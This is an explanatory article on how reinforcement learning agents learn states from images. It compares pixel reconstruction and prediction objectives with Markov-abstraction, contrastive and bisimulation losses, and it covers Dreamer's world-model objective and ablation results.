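# Pixel reconstruction, pixel prediction and state abstraction in reinforcement learning from images

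## How agents learn states from images

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. An agent that sees its surroundings only through a camera or a screen must also learn which visual information matters. A robot that opens doors needs to know the angle of the door and the position of its own hand, but a photograph spreads this information over tens of thousands of colour values, along with irrelevant details such as the wallpaper and the lighting. One popular way to help is to also train the agent's network to reconstruct the current image or predict the next one. Researchers disagree about how much this extra training helps, and about whether it conflicts with the aim of keeping only the information needed for decisions.

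### From image to action

At every time step the agent receives an observation, here a raw image, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is a single number. A policy is the rule by which it chooses. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, and the return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines state and action values within the usual formal model, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, knowing the past does not improve a prediction of what follows. The value of a state is the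 return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

A single image often breaks that assumption, because a still of a swinging pole does not show which way the pole is moving. The usual fix is to stack the last few frames into one observation. *V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for instance, feeds its agent three colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. A convolutional network, the encoder, turns these into a vector of 800 numbers called the latent state. The policy and value networks read only the latent state, so they cannot use anything the encoder discards.

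### What learning from images costs

Most experiments in this field use one of two benchmarks. Atari 100k consists of 26 Atari video games, and the agent may act only 100,000 times in each, which is about two hours of play for a person. Scores are usually scaled so that a random player gets 0 and a human tester gets 1. In the DeepMind Control Suite, the agent moves simulated bodies, from a pole on a cart to a running cheetah, by setting continuous forces at their joints. Each episode gives a return between 0 and 1,000.

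The control suite also lets researchers directly compare agents that receive a short list of true features, such as joint angles and speeds, with agents that receive rendered images, because the physics and rewards of each task stay the same. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) uses this comparison. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared the two inputs for soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, after 1,000 to 3,000 episodes of training.

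| Task | Return from images | Return from true state |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 758 | 860 |
| Finger spin | 645 | 945 |
| Ball in cup catch | 593 | 981 |
| Cheetah run | 366 | 836 |
| Reacher easy | 121 | 953 |
| Walker walk | 33 | 974 |

One algorithm learned to walk almost perfectly from the true state but learned almost nothing from images of the same environment. The images did contain enough information for walking, since PlaNet, an agent that learns a world model (a simulator of the environment, useful for planning or practice), scored 949 on the walker walk task from images.

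Seven years of work have narrowed but not closed the gap between agents that learn from images and agents that learn from true state. On acrobot swing-up, a hard task with a two-link pendulum, *NASDAQ* (2026) lists a score of 584 for the world-model agent TD-MPC2 after 500,000 steps from true state. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists 197 for the same agent from images. DreamerV3, another world-model agent, scores 230 from state and 121 from images. A single hard task, with scores from two papers, is weak evidence about the average gap, and on easy tasks the difference can be small. Kim and colleagues report that their own, newer agent averages 467 out of 1,000 over 18 medium and hard control tasks, and they write that catching up with state-based agents will probably take both better algorithms and better architectures.

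Part of the gap may come from the images rather than from learning. *CURL* (2020), which trains the encoder to match two altered views of the same image, tested this by training a network to predict the simulator's true state from three consecutive frames. The network's errors were low on tasks where the CURL agent did about as well as state-based learning, and higher on harder tasks such as cheetah run and walker walk. Three frames may not show the full state in those harder tasks. But PlaNet's score of 949 on walker walk suggests that missing information explains little of the gap on that task, at least for an agent that can use a longer history.

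### State abstraction

A compact true state is useful because someone has already discarded the information the agent doesn't need. State abstraction is the general term for doing this deliberately. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it as a function φ that maps each environment state to an abstract state, usually mapping many states to the same one. For an agent that receives images, the encoder serves as φ. It maps observations to latent states, and the agent treats observations with the same latent state identically.

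Abel's example is a wide grid hallway with an exit at the far end, where the agent can step forward, back, left or right. Its sideways position doesn't affect how soon it can get out, so φ can drop that coordinate and keep only the row. For a hallway N cells wide and M cells long, this reduces the number of states from N × M to M.

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) classified abstractions by what two states must have in common before φ may merge them, which determines how much more φ could drop. Three of their levels matter most here, and a slightly richer hallway example shows how they differ. Two hallways stand side by side and lead to the same exit. Each is three cells wide and five long, so there are 30 cells in total. Every step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. One hallway is dry. The other is icy except in the row next to the exit. On ice, a step forward slides the agent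 two rows with probability one half and otherwise leaves it in place.

The strictest level requires equal rewards and transitions. Two states may merge only if, for every action a,

R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and Σ T(s′ ∣ s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ ∣ s₂, a),

where each sum runs over the states s′ in one group, and the equality must hold for every group. Researchers call this model-irrelevance or bisimulation, and the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) treats the two names as synonyms. In the example it merges the three cells of each row, but it keeps ice apart from dry floor because the ice moves the agent differently. Ten groups remain.

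The middle level requires only that two states have equal optimal action values, Q\*(s₁, a) = Q\*(s₂, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the return under the best possible policy. A forward step on the ice gains one row on average, as it does on dry floor. A cell r rows from the exit is therefore worth −r in either hallway, and the value of each action is also the same in both, so the ice no longer matters and five groups remain.

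At the loosest level two states may merge if the best action is the same in both. The best action is always to step forward, so all 30 cells become one. (A stricter variant in the same classification also demands that the best action have the same value in both states, which brings the count back to five.)

Any grouping that satisfies a stricter level also satisfies the looser ones, but the looser levels give weaker guarantees. Walsh, Li and Littman summarise the results in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. With either of the first two levels, an agent that plans or learns over the groups ends up with a policy that is optimal in the original problem. When grouped states share only their optimal action, it may not. The optimal policy can still be written as a rule over groups, but an algorithm searching for it works with averages over states that have different values, and those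 averages can favour the wrong action. This causes no problem in the hallway, where only a forward step ever ends the walk. In a small grid world that Walsh and colleagues built, this loosest criterion kept only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with that coordinate in other instances of the same world gave a suboptimal policy.

Abstraction can also break the Markov property. If φ merges the cells of one row of the dry hallway and leaves all other cells separate, an agent that enters the merged row in the left-hand column and steps forward again will land in the left-hand column of the next row. The merged state does not contain the column, so predicting the next state requires the history. If φ instead merges every row in the same way, the next row depends only on the present row and the action. φ is then a Markov abstraction, meaning that its current latent state makes the earlier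 history irrelevant for predicting the next latent state and the reward. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021) aim for this property in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoning that nearly all reinforcement learning algorithms assume it.

### Hidden states and two kinds of noise

Many theorists use the Block MDP because it guarantees that a good abstraction exists. The model has a few hidden states, and actions move the agent among them. Each state produces images at random from its own set, and these sets never overlap. For example, there are countless possible photographs of the kitchen in a house, but none of them could be a photograph of the bathroom. A perfect mapping from images to hidden states therefore exists, but the agent isn't given it.

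Images of the same room can still vary, and *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Saran and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of variation. Independent noise is drawn afresh at every step, like the grain in photos taken in dim light. Exogenous noise persists and changes over time. The paper's example is geese wandering in the background while an agent walks along a pavement. With exogenous noise, the image depends on the hidden state s and on a second variable ξ, which changes from step to step by its own rule, whatever the agent does, and never affects s.

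Image grain and a goose in the frame are equally useless for a task such as walking. Grain is unpredictable, so storing it in the latent state does not help a model predict the next frame. But a goose that is on the left now will probably be on the left a moment later, so a model that has to predict the whole frame does better if its latent state includes the goose.

### Three training losses

To teach the encoder which 800 numbers to produce, researchers often add an auxiliary objective, a second training loss that shapes the latent state alongside the reinforcement learning loss. Here, xₜ is the observation at time t, aₜ is the action and zₜ = φ(xₜ) is the latent state. D, p and G are other networks trained with the encoder.

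| Objective | Task for the network | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | Reproduce the current image from the latent state | ‖D(zₜ) − xₜ‖² |
| Pixel prediction | Give the next image from the latent state and the action | −log p(xₜ₊₁ ∣ zₜ, aₜ) |
| Latent prediction | Give the next latent state from the present one and the action | ‖G(zₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖² |

The double bars stand for squared error, summed over all the numbers in the image or vector. In the middle row, p is a probability distribution over whole images, and learning it is density estimation. If p is a bell curve of fixed width centered on a single predicted image, the loss reduces to squared error between that prediction and the real next frame. Misra and colleagues use the logarithmic form in their proofs and squared error in their experiments. Their version leaves out the action, because their training videos do not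 record it, and the frame it predicts may be several steps ahead.

With the sizes Kim and colleagues use, the target has 63,504 numbers in the first two rows and 800 in the third. Much of the appeal of latent prediction is that it has a smaller target and never has to account for wallpaper or grain.

Training an encoder with only the latent transition model G can fail because the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and the target. If the encoder maps every image to a vector of zeros, G only has to output zeros, and the loss is exactly 0 on every transition even though the latent state contains no information. Allen and colleagues warn of this trivial solution, which is usually called representation collapse. The two pixel losses rule it out because the encoder has no influence on their targets. A decoder that always receives the same vector can produce only one image, which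 cannot match every frame.

Methods that use latent prediction therefore take precautions against collapse. Lyu and colleagues describe a typical loss, from an agent called MR.Q. It adds a term for predicting the reward, which a constant latent state cannot do if rewards vary, and another for predicting whether the episode ends. It also takes the target from a copy of the encoder, called the target encoder. The copy changes how training proceeds, but a constant encoder with a constant copy would still have zero loss on the latent term, so the reward term is still important. That term provides little training signal when rewards are rare, a problem Allen and colleagues raise for methods based on bisimulation. Problems can also arise without total collapse. Lyu and colleagues prove that bringing the predicted and actual latent states closer together does not necessarily increase the information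 they share. Total collapse is the extreme case, where both the distance and the shared information are zero.

End-to-end deep RL does without all three losses. The encoder learns only from the reinforcement learning loss, which in its simplest form asks the action value to agree with the reward plus the discounted value one step later:

(Q(zₜ, aₜ) − [rₜ + γQ(zₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)])²

The errors in Q propagate back through the value network and adjust the encoder. The middle column of the table above shows the returns this produces with a plain network. Yarats and colleagues blame the scarce training signal, since a large encoder has only one reward number per step to learn from. Kim and colleagues blame much of the problem on the network instead. Their agent has no auxiliary objective. It uses image augmentation, a different way of training the value network, and an architecture with normalisation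 and weight regularisation that keep training stable. Over 29 control and manipulation tasks, it matches or beats agents that learn by latent prediction, including TD-MPC2 and MR.Q.

Allen and colleagues argue that pixel losses push the latent state to keep everything in the image. The reinforcement learning loss may provide only a weak signal, but it doesn't train the encoder to store details such as wallpaper unless they are relevant to reward.

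## The argument that pixel objectives work against abstraction

Allen and colleagues make this argument in one paragraph of a paper that is mainly about a way to learn Markov abstractions without pixel objectives. The paragraph contains three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The first claim is that a latent state can discard nothing if a network must reconstruct the image from it, whereas state abstraction aims to discard as much as possible. The second is that pixel prediction in a stochastic environment, where the same action can have different results, requires density estimation over images, which is hard. The third is that pixel prediction performs only about as well as end-to-end deep RL. The evidence cited for this is a 2019 paper by Van Hasselt and colleagues, which compared SimPLe, an agent that trains on its own video predictions of Atari games,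 with Rainbow, which learns action values directly from play.

In principle, the claim about information matters most. Better image models could make density estimation take little compute, and better agents could overturn a performance comparison, but neither would change what a latent state must contain for a decoder to copy an image exactly.

### What exact reproduction requires

If a decoder D reproduces every image perfectly, so that D(φ(x)) = x, then the encoder φ must give each image its own latent state. If φ gave two different images the same latent state, D would return the same output for both and get at least one of them wrong. A state abstraction, however, merges images. In a Block MDP, the ideal encoder sends every photograph of the kitchen to one latent state, but exact reproduction would need a separate latent state for each photograph, even for two that differ in a single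 pixel.

Reconstructing an image can take far more information than representing the state an agent needs. If an agent moves on a 6 by 6 grid and only its position matters, the latent state has to distinguish 36 cases, which takes log₂(36), or about 5.2 bits. A raw greyscale frame of 84 by 84 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, takes 56,448 bits, almost 11,000 times as many. This ratio overstates the difference, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and a good code can exploit that. But even if a code compressed the frame a hundredfold, it would use about 560 bits, more than a hundred times as many as the position requires.

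Strictly, the proof applies only to pixel reconstruction. Pixel prediction lets the latent state drop random noise such as image grain, but not a distractor such as a wandering goose. Real decoders also don't reproduce images perfectly, so how much information a trained latent state keeps has to be measured.

Allen and colleagues acknowledge that preserving all the information in the raw observations has one advantage, which is that the latent state is Markov whenever the observations are. The earlier workshop version of their paper names pixel prediction as the only existing approach that addressed the Markov property. But they argue that this property is not enough. A stack of frames is already a Markov state in a Block MDP, and if that alone made learning easy, an agent trained end to end on images would need no help.

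### When it is safe to discard information

Allen and colleagues say the agent can safely discard the rest of the observation as long as the abstraction is Markov and accurately simulates the original process. They show what goes wrong otherwise with a small deterministic example that has four states, x₀ to x₃, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The abstraction merges x₁ and x₂ and keeps x₀ and x₃ separate.

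One can picture x₀ as a kitchen, x₃ as a study, and x₁ and x₂ as the two ends of the corridor between them. Action a₁ takes the agent from either room into the near end of the corridor, and a₀ takes it from the corridor into the nearest room. The abstraction treats both ends as a single state, "corridor".

An agent that acts at random spends equal time at each end, so a model built on the merged state gives a probability of 0.5 that a₀ leads from the corridor to the kitchen. But if the agent came out of the kitchen one step ago, it is at the kitchen end, and the true probability is 1. The merged state is therefore not Markov. Remembering one extra step doesn't solve the problem in general, because the agent can repeat a₁ any number of times without leaving the corridor. After N repetitions, it has to remember which room it left N + 1 steps earlier.

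The merged model makes a fully predictable world look random, with probabilities that depend on how the agent behaves. An agent that spent most of its time in the kitchen would need a probability closer to 1. Since a learning agent keeps changing its policy, a model with fixed probabilities goes out of date. Allen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that algorithms with a guaranteed limit on their mistakes in the original problem can make arbitrarily many in the abstract one.

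The formal definition uses a belief distribution, B(x ∣ z), which is the probability of each image x given the latent state z. An abstraction is Markov if this distribution stays the same when it is also conditioned on any number of past latent states and actions. In the corridor, B gives each end a probability of 1/2 when only the current state is known, but gives the kitchen end a probability of 1 once the history includes the kitchen, so the abstraction is not Markov.

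This definition is stricter than requiring the next latent state to be predictable from the present one. A collapsed encoder, which maps every image to the same latent state, meets that weaker requirement but fails the definition in any nontrivial environment, because the history still contains a lot of information about which image the agent is seeing.

### Two conditions in place of a pixel model

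Checking the definition directly requires the transition probabilities between images, which are unknown and hard to estimate. Allen and colleagues therefore look for conditions that are easier to learn and that guarantee the definition is met.

Their starting point is the inverse model, the probability that a particular action took the agent from x to x′. It follows from Bayes' theorem:

I(a ∣ x′, x) = T(x′ ∣ x, a) π(a ∣ x) / P(x′ ∣ x)

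π(a ∣ x) is the probability that the policy chooses action a given image x, and P(x′ ∣ x) is the probability of reaching x′ from x, averaged over the policy's actions. The inverse model condition requires that the probability of a having been the action taken between x and x′ be the same whether it is computed from the two images or from their latent states.

The density ratio condition compares how likely an image is as the next one with how likely it is in general:

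P(z′ ∣ z) / P(z′) = P(x′ ∣ z) / P(x′)

The left ratio is for latent states and the right ratio is for images. The condition requires them to be equal for every image x′ that the encoder maps to z′.

The 6 by 6 grid shows why a ratio is easier to work with than a full distribution. An agent that moves at random from a square in the middle goes to any given neighbour with probability 1/4. Over a long walk it spends 1/36 of its time on that neighbour, so the ratio is 9. Any particular noisy photograph of the neighbouring square has a tiny probability, because the camera could have produced countless others. But the chance that the camera produces this photograph on that square multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it cancels and the ratio is still 9. The method therefore doesn't need to model the noise or estimate a density over images.

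A simple classification task is enough to learn the ratio. The researchers take a batch of real transitions (x, x′), label them 1, then shuffle the second images to make false transitions and label those 0. A network receives the two latent states and estimates the probability p that the pair is real. With equal numbers of real and false pairs, the best possible answer satisfies

p / (1 − p) = P(x′ ∣ x) / P(x′)

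The best answer is p = 0.9 for the neighbouring square in the grid and 0 for a square that the agent can't reach in one step. Learning by such comparisons is called contrastive learning, and CURL is another example.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that φ is a Markov abstraction if both conditions hold at every time step, for every policy that depends only on the latent state. The core of the proof takes two steps. Rearranging the density ratio condition gives

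P(x′) / P(z′) = P(x′ ∣ z) / P(z′ ∣ z)

The left side is the belief about the current image given only the current latent state z′, and the right side is the belief given the previous latent state z as well. They are equal, so z adds no information about the image once z′ is known. The inverse model condition ensures that the previous action adds none either. If all image pairs that map to the same pair of latent states imply the same action probabilities, then knowing the action can't help to tell those images apart. One step of history therefore adds no information beyond z′, and by induction the same holds for any number of steps.

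### Why the inverse model is not enough

The inverse model condition holds in the corridor example. The only way into the corridor from a room is a₁ and the only way out is a₀, so the action can be identified from every transition, with or without the merger. A network trained to predict the action from the merged states would make no errors, but the abstraction isn't Markov.

The density ratio condition rules out merging the two ends of the corridor. A random agent is at each end equally often, so the kitchen end makes up half of the corridor's total probability, but all of it when the agent has just left the kitchen. The ratio for the kitchen end is therefore twice the ratio for the merged corridor, while the ratio for the study end is 0. In the classification task, a shuffled pair might show the kitchen followed by the study end. The network can recognise that pair as false only if the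 encoder gives the two ends separate states, so the classification loss favours an encoder that does. Allen and colleagues also prove that, when the inverse model condition holds, the density ratio condition is necessary for a Markov abstraction.

Other researchers have tried to strengthen inverse models by training them to predict actions from states several steps apart. According to *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), most of these methods have to fix the number of steps in advance, so they may miss information relevant to control. The paper's method, action-bisimulation, instead learns a distance between states that carries information about actions through time.

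### From the theorem to a training loss

The training objective of Allen and colleagues is a weighted sum:

L = α L_Inv + β L_Ratio + η L_Smooth

L_Inv is the error in predicting the action from two successive latent states, and L_Ratio is the error in telling real pairs from shuffled ones. L_Smooth is optional and has no role in the theorem. It penalises successive latent states that lie further apart than a set distance, because smooth representations tend to make learning easier.

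This objective uses neither a decoder nor the reward. It still penalizes representation collapse, because a constant latent state contains no information about the action or about which pairs are real. With four equally likely actions, a collapsed encoder could not reduce the action loss below ln 4 (about 1.39) or the classification loss below ln 2 (about 0.69).

Minimising these losses satisfies the theorem's conditions only approximately. The action loss also becomes less useful later in training. If the policy settles on one fixed action for each latent state, the inverse model condition holds automatically, and predicting the action teaches the encoder little. The authors expect this loss to help most early on, when the agent's actions are still varied.

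### The experiments

The first test used the 6 by 6 grid. The agent received noisy images of its position and moved at random, with no rewards. Allen and colleagues used this experience to train encoders that compressed each image to two numbers. One encoder combined the action and classification losses, without the smoothness term. Others used the action loss alone, the classification loss alone, pixel prediction or pixel reconstruction. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained DQN, a standard algorithm for learning action values, to reach a target square from the encoder's output. They ran this with 300 random seeds, and also trained DQN on the true coordinates and on the images with no pretraining.

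With the combined loss, DQN learned as well as it did from the true coordinates, clearly better than DQN trained end to end, and better than with either pixel objective. The action loss alone did about equally well, so the part of the objective that the theorem adds to an ordinary inverse model made no visible difference in this grid. Allen and colleagues reply that the result may not hold in other environments. The corridor example supports them, but this experiment doesn't.

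Similarly, in plots of the two-number latent states, the combined loss and the action loss both recovered the 6 by 6 layout of the grid, while the encoders trained only by classification or only by pixel reconstruction often failed to converge. In the workshop version, Allen and colleagues increased pretraining from 3,000 to 30,000 updates, which improved both of these encoders but did not change the results dramatically.

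This is evidence that pixel reconstruction is a poor way to find a tiny latent state, but only weak evidence that it keeps everything in the image. Two 32-bit numbers hold at most 64 bits, so no encoder in this test could have kept a whole noisy image. If reconstruction did harm here, either the encoder used those two numbers for the wrong details or the objective was hard to optimise.

The second test used image-based tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 10 seeds each. Allen and colleagues started from RAD, which combines soft actor-critic with random changes to the training images, such as shifted crops. They pretrained the encoder on the agent's initial random experience, without rewards, and then kept using their loss during reinforcement learning. The pretraining data counted towards the total, so their agent had no extra experience.

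The new agent learned faster than plain RAD on four tasks and slower on one. Its final performance was usually the same, but was better on one task and worse on another, so the benefit was mostly in learning speed. The margins were larger against the other baselines, which included CURL, two agents based on bisimulation (DeepMDP and DBC) and SAC-AE, Yarats and colleagues' agent, which trains a decoder alongside soft actor-critic. The new agent was even slightly ahead of a hypothetical agent that used the best baseline for each task.

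These results show that an objective without pixels can improve on a strong end-to-end agent, but they are less informative about whether pixel objectives do harm. SAC-AE was the only baseline in this test that reconstructs images, and it lacks the image augmentation that the new agent takes from RAD, so either difference could contribute to the gap between them. Adding a decoder to RAD would have been a cleaner comparison. A further experiment that used RBF-DQN, a different learning algorithm, without augmentation gave similar results, which makes it less likely that augmentation explains the whole advantage. The comparison also left out the stronger world-model agents of the time that trained on pixels, such as SLAC and Dreamer, although the paper describes both as misaligned with abstraction.

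### Using reward to decide what matters

The control suite is only a mild test of an argument about irrelevant detail because its backgrounds are plain. In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) point out that in popular simulations almost any change in the image is likely to matter for the task. A self-driving car's cameras, by contrast, mostly record things that don't matter, such as cloud shapes and building details.

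They reached the same conclusion about reconstruction a year before Allen and colleagues. They add that contrastive methods have a similar problem when their only aim is to predict the future, because such methods try to capture everything predictable.

That criticism also applies to the classification loss of Allen and colleagues. If a goose drifts across the background, a shuffled pair will often show it jumping from one side to the other, so storing the goose in the latent state makes shuffled pairs easier to spot. Their theory permits this because anything in the scene that persists from step to step counts as part of the hidden state, even if the agent has no use for it.

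Zhang and colleagues use reward to separate the useful from the useless. A feature of the scene is relevant if it affects the reward now, or if it affects something that will affect the reward later. They turn this into a measure of distance between states, the bisimulation metric:

d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₐ [(1 − c) |R(sᵢ, a) − R(sⱼ, a)| + c W(T(· ∣ sᵢ, a), T(· ∣ sⱼ, a))]

The first part is the difference in immediate reward. In the second part, W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one probability distribution into another, like moving earth from one pile to another. Moving a unit of probability between two states takes work equal to the distance d between them, so the definition is recursive. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the future. Two states are at distance 0 when they are strictly bisimilar, like the cells in one row of the dry hallway. States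 that behave almost alike are close together, although under the strict definition they are different.

Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder so that ordinary distances between latent states match this metric. It takes a batch of past experience and shuffles a copy to form pairs. For each pair it minimises

(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ W₂(P̂(· ∣ zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· ∣ zⱼ, aⱼ)))²

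The first term is the L1 distance between the two latent states. The other two terms form the target, which is the difference in reward plus the discounted W₂ distance between the predicted distributions over the next latent states. The learned model P̂ predicts these distributions as Gaussians, for which W₂ has a simple formula. The latent states inside P̂ stay fixed during this update, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by changing the target. The loss uses the actions the agent took instead of maximizing over actions, which doesn't scale to images.

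For example, suppose two images show a highway with the same traffic, one at noon and one at dusk, and the agent takes the same action in both. The rewards are equal. If the predicted next latent states are also equal, the target distance is 0, and the loss pulls the two latent states together even though the sky is a different colour. Now suppose a lorry blocks the lane in one image, the rewards are 1 and 0.2, and the predicted next latent states are 0.5 apart. With γ = 0.99, the target distance is 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.5, or about 1.3, so the encoder has to map the two images to different latent states.

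Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss from merging states that are close but not identical. If the encoder groups states within a distance ε, the optimal value in the grouped problem differs from the true one by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). The error vanishes as ε goes to 0, so the approach is sound in the limit, but the bound is loose in practical settings. With γ and c both at 0.99, it comes to 20,000 times ε, so it is informative only when the groups are extremely fine. A further term, multiplied by the same large factor, accounts for errors in learning the distances.

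The reliance on reward is also the method's main weakness. If every reward is the same, a collapsed encoder brings this loss to 0. Allen and colleagues argue for an objective that needs no reward largely because of this risk. They also object that DBC's distances depend on the current policy, so the representation has to change whenever the policy does.

The encoder also learns to ignore different things in different tasks. Zhang and colleagues expect a latent state learned for walking to transfer to running, because the two rewards depend on the same features of the robot's body. They don't expect it to transfer to picking up objects, because objects don't affect the walking reward, so the encoder will have learned to discard them. An encoder trained with Allen and colleagues' combined loss would keep an object that the agent can move, because the object's position helps to predict which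 action moved it.

Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with their account of when reconstruction hurts. SLAC, which learns a model of the dynamics with a reconstruction loss, generally did best on plain backgrounds, and DBC outperformed it only when distracting things moved behind the robot. So the case against reconstruction depends heavily on how much of the image is irrelevant.

Removing the decoder doesn't solve the problem on its own either. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) starts from a world model that learns by latent prediction and notes that its latent states typically mix useful information with nuisance features. It adds another encoder on top, trained with a bisimulation loss like DBC's, so that states equivalent for control end up close together.

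## The argument for keeping pixels as the training target

Most researchers who train agents on pixels accept that images contain details that are irrelevant to any decision, but they keep the image as a target because they think the alternatives teach the encoder too little. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series. *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first and set out the basic case.

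### A training signal at every step

They expect the world model to improve if it learns about the images as well as the rewards, because in practice experience is limited and rewards can be rare. They concede that, with enough varied experience, an encoder trained only to predict rewards should learn everything a control task requires.

Reconstructing images gives the encoder much more feedback than predicting rewards. Dreamer's images are 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, so the decoder has 12,288 numbers to match at each step, while the reward is a single number. Many of the pixel values are redundant. But if the reward stays at zero for thousands of steps, the encoder learns almost nothing from a reward loss, while an image loss still penalises it for confusing a cave with a forest.

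To get a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player has to obtain a sequence of 12 items in an episode of at most 36,000 steps, and every episode takes place in a new world. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) ran DreamerV3, the third version of the agent, on this task with its default settings. Every run found a diamond within 100 million steps, without human demonstrations. Several strong comparison agents got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. The experiment tested the whole agent, so it can't show how much the image loss contributed.

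An image target also prevents representation collapse. Dreamer needs this more than most agents do, because one term of its loss favours collapse.

### The Dreamer objective, term by term

Dreamer's world model learns from recorded sequences of images, actions and rewards. At each step the encoder combines the new image with the previous latent state and action, so the latent state can hold information that a single frame lacks, such as speed. Leaving aside differences between versions, the loss is

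L = Σₜ [ −ln p(xₜ ∣ zₜ) − ln p(rₜ ∣ zₜ) + β KL( q(zₜ ∣ zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ ∣ zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) ) ]

Here q is the encoder's probability distribution over latent states given the new image, and p stands for the other networks' predictions.

The first term is pixel reconstruction, which takes the form of squared error in DreamerV2 (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*). Reconstruction avoids most of the difficulty with density estimation that Allen and colleagues raise against pixel prediction. The latent state already reflects the current image, so the decoder doesn't have to spread its probability over many possible next images. The model instead represents uncertainty about the future in the latent state, which is much smaller than an image.

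The second term trains the latent state to predict the reward. DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 add a similar term for whether the episode continues.

The third term keeps the latent state predictable. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's latent state with a transition model's prediction, made before the image arrives. Suppose a door is equally likely to be open or shut, and the latent state records which. When the door comes into view, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the door then stays as it is, the transition model can predict its state at the next step, and the divergence falls to almost zero. Image grain changes unpredictably at every step, so storing it in the latent state increases the loss each time.

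The constant β sets the weight of predictability relative to image accuracy. In the first two versions of Dreamer, Hafner and colleagues used 1 for control tasks and 0.1 for Atari. They explain in the DreamerV3 paper that no single value suited every task. Complex 3D scenes contain details that control doesn't need, so they call for a large β. In games with a static background, a single pixel may matter, and a large β would erase it from the model's state.

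DreamerV3 uses the same settings for every task. It splits the third term into two losses. One, with weight 1, trains the transition model to predict the encoder's latent state. The other, with weight 0.1, trains the encoder to produce latent states that are easier to predict. Neither loss has any effect when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so the encoder can take a little new information from every image without penalty, such as the 0.69 nats in the door example.

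The third term is also the one that favours collapse, because a constant latent state makes the divergence zero. Where rewards are rare, the image term is the main safeguard against collapse.

### Learning inside the model

Dreamer learns its policy from trajectories simulated by the world model, rather than directly from the recorded experience. It trains two more networks on these trajectories, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the future return from a latent state.

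Each imagined episode starts from a latent state that the encoder computed from real images. The actor picks an action, the transition model produces the next latent state, and the reward predictor supplies a reward. After 15 such steps the simulation stops, and the critic's estimate v stands in for everything later:

R = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ¹⁴r₁₅ + γ¹⁵v(z₁₅)

The actor learns to maximize an average of such sums with different cut-off points. Without the critic, the agent would ignore any reward more than 15 steps away.

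No images appear in this loop, so the simulation is cheap. During training on one Atari game, DreamerV2 learned from 468 billion imagined latent states and only 50 million real inputs, in under 10 days on one graphics processor. The decoder does nothing here, because its only job is to train the encoder. (DIAMOND, a different world-model agent, does generate images and trains its policy on them.)

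### What happens without the image term

In the first Dreamer paper, Hafner and colleagues compared three ways to train the world model on the DeepMind Control Suite, with five random seeds each. One used the full loss. Another kept only the reward and predictability terms. The third replaced the decoder with a network that guesses the latent state from the image, and trained it with a contrastive loss:

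ln q(zₜ ∣ xₜ) − ln Σ q(zₜ ∣ x′)

The sum runs over the images x′ in the training batch, so the loss favours latent states that fit their own image better than they fit the others. Reconstruction did best on most tasks. The contrastive version solved about half of the tasks, and reward prediction alone was not sufficient. Hafner and colleagues add that the reward-only version might need more experience. The contrastive version also lacked the altered views of each image that CURL introduced the following year.

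The DreamerV2 experiment was larger, with 55 Atari games and 200 million frames per game. Hafner and colleagues kept all the networks but stopped the gradients from either image or reward prediction from reaching the latent states. When they blocked the image gradients, the decoder still learned to reconstruct images, but its errors no longer trained the encoder. The table gives results for a slightly earlier version of the agent than the one in their main comparison. The median score is normalized by random and human play, as usual. The record score is the agent's score as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1 for each game and then averaged over games.

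| Version | Median score | Record score | Games better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 1.64 | 0.25 | – |
| No reward signal to the encoder | 1.68 | 0.24 | 15 / 22 / 18 |
| No image signal to the encoder | 0.04 | 0.01 | 3 / 51 / 1 |

An agent whose encoder learned only from images and predictability played about as well as the full agent, while an agent without the image signal was barely better than random.

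DreamerV2 reached a median score of only 0.04 when its encoder got no training signal from the image loss. This is strong evidence that DreamerV2 depends on that loss, but weaker evidence that agents in general need one. DQN has no image loss and reached a median of 0.65 on the same games. Its encoder learns from errors in its value estimates. DreamerV2's encoder does not learn from actor or critic errors, so without the image loss it had little to learn from except reward prediction and a term that favours collapse.

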